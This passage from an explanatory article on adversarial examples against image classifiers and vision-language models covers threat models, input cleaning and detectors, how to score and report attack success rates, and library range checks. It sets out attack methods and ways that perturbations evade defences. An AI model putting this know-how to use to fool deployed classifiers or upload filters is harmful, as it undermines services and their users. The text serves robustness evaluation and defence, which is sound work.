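| cAdv | colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
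| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

All six attacks failed the test. The smallest gap, 1.1 points for AdvPP, was more than five times the test's margin, and AdvPP rarely fooled the model. The most successful attack was also the most obvious. All of these pictures were legal, since they were displayed to the participants as ordinary images on a screen.

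ACA searches along the manifold that a diffusion model has learned. According to Fazlija and colleagues, its results only vaguely resemble the originals and usually show the main object in an abstract form. These results are less plausible than the manifold argument implies, because a learned manifold can include pictures that don't look like real photographs.

Automatic image-quality scores were a poor substitute for human judgment. A ranking that combined several standard measures put Natural Color Fool first, although people found its images the least convincing.

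The ratings measure whether people suspect an alteration, not whether the label still fits. A recoloured lizard can look fake even though the label "lizard" is still correct. The participants also knew to look for altered pictures, so someone glancing at a photograph would probably notice less. None of the six attacks had a norm budget on its pixels, and a change of half a grey level per pixel, like the one in the curve experiment, could well pass this test even though the altered image no longer lies where the data does.

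### Does an attacker need plausible inputs?

If nothing checks the inputs, an attacker who can submit any file has no reason to make it plausible. The noise pictures support this point, because the classifiers labeled them with high confidence.

Requiring high confidence wouldn't help, and with a robust network it could do harm. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about the CIFAR10 photographs they classify correctly. A threshold of 0.9 would reject many of those photographs and accept pictures built to exceed it. With CLIP, a threshold of 0.6 would reject typical photographs and accept the noise.

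Another option is to clean the input. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures that had been through JPEG compression or a denoising network, which should remove faint, unnatural detail. The table gives the typical change per value, in grey levels, that was enough for an attack to succeed on 90% of food photographs at 400 by 400 pixels.

| Classifier | No cleaning | JPEG | Denoising |
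|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| CLIP-based | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.85 |

Denoising helped the CLIP-based classifier considerably, but the attack still needed a change of less than one grey level. JPEG compression slightly reduced the change needed. Rounding to 8 bits might stop more of these attacks than either method, unless the attacker searches in whole grey levels.

A separate detector could also reject altered pictures. Fazlija and colleagues had GPT-4o rate pictures on the same scale as their participants. It rated 95% of the Natural Color Fool pictures negatively but only 29% of those from AdvPP, and it did not give a positive rating to 4.2% of the real photographs. If one upload in 1,000 were an attack and the service rejected everything without a positive rating, it would turn away about 42 genuine pictures for each attack submitted. Detectors can also be attacked.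 Kindermans and Staats note that attackers broke earlier defences that relied on a learned manifold, and they attribute this to the difficulty of learning the manifold well.

These experiments support the reply for systems that classify whatever numbers they receive. They don't cover a deployed service, which may limit file types, compare an upload with earlier ones or send doubtful cases to a person.

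The reply also assumes that an implausible input is useful to the attacker. Someone trying to get a banned photograph past an upload filter gains nothing from static that the filter labels "cat", because the photograph has to remain recognisable to the people who will view it. It doesn't have to look untouched, so even the garish colours of Natural Color Fool might work. Similarly, a malicious program has to keep working, but it doesn't have to resemble typical software.

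An attacker who can only put an object in front of a camera cannot set pixel values directly. The sensor records only values between black and white, so every picture is legal, but the lens and the sensor's noise blur or hide fine changes before the picture reaches the model. The attacker therefore has to find a picture that a camera can take and that the model gets wrong.

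## How should attack claims be judged and reported?

Whether an illegal example matters depends on who the attacker is and how the input reaches the model. A threat model is a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that most papers on defences don't describe a realistic one. They found well over fifty papers with the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input from the data and may add a perturbation up to a fixed norm. They looked for a real system that would hold attackers to these rules and couldn't find a compelling example.

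They sort attackers by what they may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change to a given input that people can't detect | none found |
| Any change that keeps a given input's content | streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks real to people | a disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Any input with a certain kind of content | spam, or malware that still works |
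| Any input at all | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The valid range doesn't appear in this table. Gilmer and colleagues treat limits that come from the attacker's tools separately, and the valid range is one of them. For example, an attacker can heavily crop a streamed boxing match or hold any mask up to a phone, but can't make a pixel brighter than white.

### What the attacker can send

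The relevant success rate depends on what the system does with an illegal value.

| How the input arrives | What the model receives | Successes that count |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit image file | whole numbers from 0 to 255 | those that survive saving |
| Raw numbers, and the system rejects illegal inputs | legal inputs only | legal examples |
| Raw numbers, and the system clips them | the clipped input | those that survive clipping |
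| Raw numbers, and the system doesn't check | any numbers | all of them |

A service may accept raw numbers from an attacker even if its designers didn't intend it to. Suppose a phone app resizes and normalises a photograph, then sends the resulting numbers to a server. Unless the server checks for invalid values, an attacker who modifies the app can submit a pixel value that no photograph could produce.

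Such an attacker may have easier options, though. If the app also receives the label and acts on it, the attacker can change the label directly. When an attacker has an easier route that needs no classification error, Gilmer and colleagues see this as a sign that the threat model has missed something important. For example, an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

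They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model gets an ordinary input wrong. Every input in this attack is legal, and it works against any model with a nonzero error rate. Some defences increase the number of ordinary errors, which makes this attack more effective.

A legal attack can also break a defence by making larger changes than the defence was trained to resist. Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest MNIST defence of the time, which its designers had trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Drawing a randomly placed line across a digit fooled it after a median of six tries. The digit was still readable, and the altered image was legal because it could be stored as an ordinary image file.

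Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, partly disagrees with this criticism. He notes in the paper that research on small perturbations can reveal basic weaknesses in neural networks, which may later matter for security. Small perturbations are also practical because, if a change is too small to alter an object's class, the experimenter can reuse the original label instead of asking a person to check each altered picture.

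*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a realistic adversary for a defence presented as improving security, but for one presented as robust in the worst case, it requires only that the threat model capture the set of allowed perturbations. A paper on worst-case robustness can study illegal inputs, provided that it doesn't describe its results as attacks on an image-upload service.

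Threat models can also restrict the attacker too much. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) advises against unrealistic restrictions and says the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model. Restricting the attacker to the valid range is realistic when a service accepts only 8-bit files, because the file format imposes that limit on every attacker.

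### What illegal examples can still show

Illegal examples can show the shape of a model's decision boundary, the surface where its label changes. Suppose a two-pixel picture has values (0.9, 0.5), and its label changes once 4x₁ + 3x₂ has risen by 1. The shortest change that does this is (0.16, 0.12), with a length of 0.2, but it raises the first pixel to 1.06, above the maximum of 1. The shortest legal change is (0.1, 0.2), with a length of about 0.224. Ignoring the range can only shorten the minimum distance, so an exact minimum found that way is a lower bound on the legal one. Most attacks only estimate the minimum, so their results don't guarantee such a bound.

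The definition in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce, 2019) requires the nearest adversarial example to belong to C, the set of valid inputs. By that definition, the point (1.06, 0.62) isn't an adversarial example, although it still helps to locate the boundary.

An illegal example can also reveal a missing input check. A tester can send a service an ordinary picture with one out-of-range value, such as 383, and see whether the service returns a label. If it does, the owner can fix the flaw by rejecting or clipping such values. This test doesn't require an adversarial perturbation, and it gives no information about attacks that stay within the valid range.

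Clipping would distort the results of some research. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) looked for recognisable shapes in perturbations and deliberately left the attacked pictures unclipped. For each of 200 ImageNet pictures, they attacked ten noisy copies on each of 270 networks and averaged the 2,700 perturbations. For attacks that could produce any wrong label, the average looked like a negative of the original picture. With the negative reversed, people who saw only the averaged BIM perturbation picked the right class from 20 options about 81% of the time.

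Clipping could have produced this resemblance by itself. With clipping, a perturbation can only darken a white pixel, so the reversed perturbation would be bright wherever the picture was white. Suppose the perturbations were pure noise that moved every value up or down by 0.02 at random. Clipping would cancel the upward moves at white pixels and the downward moves at black ones, leaving average changes of −0.01 and 0.01. Averaging 2,700 perturbations would reduce the random variation at each pixel to about 0.0002, so the black and white areas of the picture would stand out clearly.

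Menn and colleagues also tested the averaged perturbations as attacks by moving every value 0.02, about five grey levels, in the direction of the average perturbation. For BIM, this cut the average accuracy of four networks not used in the averaging from 81.8% to 13.2%. The pictures were unclipped, so the 13.2% doesn't measure accuracy under legal attack.

Random changes of the same size left accuracy at 82.0%. If Menn and colleagues also left the randomly changed pictures unclipped, out-of-range values alone can't explain the drop. A negative also darkens bright areas and lightens dark ones, which moves values away from the bounds, so clipping would probably have removed little of the effect.

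### Scoring an attack on 1,000 inputs

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 pictures correctly, and an attack that doesn't enforce the valid range makes it misclassify 950 of them. Of those 950 pictures, 600 are legal. After clipping, the model still misclassifies 700: the 600 legal ones, which clipping doesn't change, and 100 of the 350 illegal ones. The experimenter then reruns the attack with the same budget, enforcing the range at every step, and the model misclassifies 900 pictures.

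| Pictures fooled | What the result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| 950, ignoring the range | An attacker who can send any numbers can cause errors on at least 95% of the pictures. | Someone uploading image files could do the same. |
| 600, already legal | The original attack succeeds on 60% if the system rejects illegal inputs. | The other 40% are safe from legal attacks. |
| 700, after clipping | The original attack succeeds on 70% if the system clips its inputs. | Clipping protects the other 30%. |
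| 900, range enforced | Legal attacks can cause errors on at least 90%. | The other 10% are robust. |

An experimenter who reports 95% as the success rate of a realistic image attack wrongly counts 350 illegal pictures as successes. Discarding those pictures and concluding that the model withstands legal attacks on 40% of inputs overstates its robustness, because the rerun shows that it withstands them on at most 10%.

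As FENCE did with malicious web domains, the rerun finds legal examples where the original attack produced only illegal ones.

Removing the 350 illegal cases from the denominator also gives a misleading success rate of 600 out of 650, or 92%. This is close to the rerun's 90% only by coincidence. If the original attack had produced 100 legal examples and 850 illegal ones, the same calculation would give 100 out of 150, or 67%, while the rerun could still have fooled the model on 900 pictures.

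The rerun may also fail on some pictures where the clipped attack succeeded. If it fails on 30 of the 700 clipped successes, legal attacks have fooled the model on 930 pictures in total. The experimenter should therefore record which pictures each attack succeeded on, as well as how many. Both attacks failed on the remaining 70 pictures, but showing that the model is robust on them would require a proof that no legal perturbation within the budget changes their labels.

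Now suppose the rerun had fooled the model on 970 pictures. The original attack would also have allowed every example the rerun found, so the original search must have missed some of them. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a model appears more robust against an attacker with more options, and it is a sign that the evaluation was incomplete.

The actual counts of 950 and 900 don't show this problem, but they don't prove that the valid range protects 50 pictures either. The two runs might have differed in their random starting points or their code. *AttackBench* (2024) reports success rates for the L2 version of DeepFool of 98.6% in the Foolbox library and 84.9% in the ART library. The gap of about 14 percentage points is nearly three times the gap between 950 and 900. The experimenter should use the same code, number of steps and starting points for both runs, and change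 only the range constraint.

The choice between 60% and 90% can affect the decision to use a defence. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model is better than the undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. For a similar calculation here, suppose the undefended model labels 95% of ordinary pictures correctly, and a defended model labels 85% of them and 50% of attacked pictures correctly.

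| Attack success used in the calculation | Undefended accuracy under attack | Share of attacked inputs above which the defence is better |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.5% | about 20% |
| 60% | 38% | about 45% |

If attacks make up 30% of the inputs, the 60% figure would lead the owner to reject a defence that would have reduced the number of errors.

### What to report

A reader needs the following information to judge whether an attack is legal and how much its success rate proves:

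1. The bounds and their source. "From 0 to 1" could describe either the format range or the observed range, and an example can be legal by only one of them.

2. The space in which the budget and bounds apply. This should normally be the original pixels, before resizing and normalisation. Bicubic resizing, which estimates new pixels from a weighted average with some negative weights, can turn neighbouring values of 0, 1, 1 and 0 into 1.125 at the midpoint. A range check after resizing would then reject a legal picture. An attacker who uploads a large photograph also needs the perturbation to survive the service's resizing, which an attack on an already resized picture doesn't test.

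3. The constraint method. The report should say whether the attack enforced the range at every step or only at the end, because late clipping can make a vulnerable model look robust. It should also name the library and version, since the same attack can behave differently in different code.

4. Success before clipping, after clipping, and after saving and reloading the file. The experimenter has to run the model again on the reloaded picture, because rounding can undo an attack. The file should use a lossless format such as PNG, since JPEG compression changes the pixel values again.

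5. The legality rate and its denominator. In the example above, 600 legal pictures are 63% of the 950 successes but 60% of the 1,000 inputs. If another attack fools only 10 inputs and all 10 examples are legal, its legality rate is 100%, although it is a much weaker attack.

6. The share of coordinates that are illegal, and the largest overshoot. An average overshoot of 0.01 grey levels over 150,528 values could mean that every value is slightly out of range. It could also mean that six values are out of range by about 250 levels each. Clipping would barely alter the first picture but could remove most of a sparse attack from the second.

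7. The numerical tolerance of the range check. Normalising a white pixel and converting it back can give 1.0000001 instead of 1. A check with no tolerance could then reject an unaltered photograph. Running the check on the original pictures will reveal this problem, because all of them should pass.

The general checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also includes reporting the model's accuracy without an attack, all the attack's settings, and tests with increasing budgets. With a large enough budget, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing, even if attacked inputs must stay within the valid range. For example, an L∞ budget of 128 grey levels lets an attacker turn every picture into the same grey square. The model must then give every picture the same label, so its accuracy is at most 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. If a range-enforced attack with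 that budget leaves accuracy at 40%, the attack is missing errors that must exist.

### A study that checked its saved images

The August 2026 study *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* reports most of this information. Its attacks change a model's confidence without changing its answer, so "success" means something different than it does for attacks that change a label, but the same checks apply to both.

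The study assumes an attacker who controls the picture and can compute the model's gradients, for example because its weights are public. The attacks change the original colour values, and the experimenters store the results as 8-bit images.

The 120,000 stored images come from four models, three sets of 1,000 questions, five confidence measures and two directions, since each attack was run both to raise and to lower confidence. For every combination of model and question set, the largest change to any value was exactly eight grey levels. The largest change in each image averaged between 7.6 and 7.9 levels. The study reports that these averages exclude images identical to their originals after saving, and gives the amount by which including them would lower the figures.

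The experimenters also ran the model again on the final images. In the main test, the model gave exactly the same answer as it had for the original picture on 11,959 of 12,000 images, and they excluded the other 41. When an attack found no usable change, they kept the original picture and its confidence score in the results. Dropping those cases would have made the attack look stronger.

The study judges the size of its perturbations by comparing them with ordinary image edits. On LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, the attacked images scored 0.067 on average, compared with 0.006 for saving a picture as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The study also reports that the perturbation is visible on close inspection in a minority of images.

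An 8-bit file can't contain an illegal value, so every saved image would pass a range check even if the attack had ignored the range. The check is therefore informative only before the image is saved. In this study, the projection at every step had already kept the values legal.

The budget check on the saved files is more useful because it can detect errors made during saving. Suppose an attack raises a white pixel to 1.1, or about 280 grey levels. Some code converts this to an 8-bit number by subtracting 256, which leaves 24 and turns the pixel almost black. The saved picture passes a range check, but the pixel has changed by 231 levels, far more than a budget of eight allows.

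A server may also process a legal file before the model receives it. In the study, JPEG compression at quality 50 shrank the range over which the attacks could move the confidence scores by between a quarter and two thirds. A claim about a particular service should therefore include a test with that service's compression and resizing.

### What libraries and benchmarks enforce

The attack library Foolbox requires the user to supply a lower and an upper bound when preparing a PyTorch model for attack. According to an older page of its documentation, these are limits on pixel values, usually 0 and 1 or 0 and 255, and normalisation is a separate setting. Foolbox can therefore apply the bounds before normalisation, but the user must supply the right ones. It also has a function that changes the bounds, for example lowering the upper bound from 255 to 1, and adjusts the preprocessing to match.

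The Torchattacks documentation requires input images to lie between 0 and 1. SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet dataset* notes that setting the bounds to "None" removes them. A report that names only the library therefore doesn't establish that its examples are legal.

A benchmark can check the finished images instead. The *mnist challenge* invited attackers to submit altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images, with every pixel between 0 and 1. The organisers ran a script to confirm that each submission was valid before they reported how their secret model classified it. This procedure works for any attack because it doesn't depend on how the attacker produced the images.

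The published *run attack* script in another repository includes such a check, which rejects a submission if any value is above 1.0001 or below −0.0001. That tolerance is about 0.03 grey levels, which rounding to an 8-bit image would remove, but it is much larger than ordinary calculation errors. The script also checks for NaN, the marker computers use for an undefined number. Any comparison with NaN is false, so a check that only tested for values that were too high or too low would accept it.

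An attack can pass a range check and still search poorly. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) tested 102 attacks on nine networks and found that APGD achieved the best or nearly the best results in its original code and in the AdvLib library, but performed far worse in ART. An experimenter using the ART version could greatly overestimate a model's robustness even if every example were legal.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) identifies the same implementation error in the PGD code of CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. It recommends retesting defences with a corrected, stronger version of the attack. Repeating an evaluation in another of these libraries might not have exposed the error, so experimenters should also compare the result with that of a different kind of attack.
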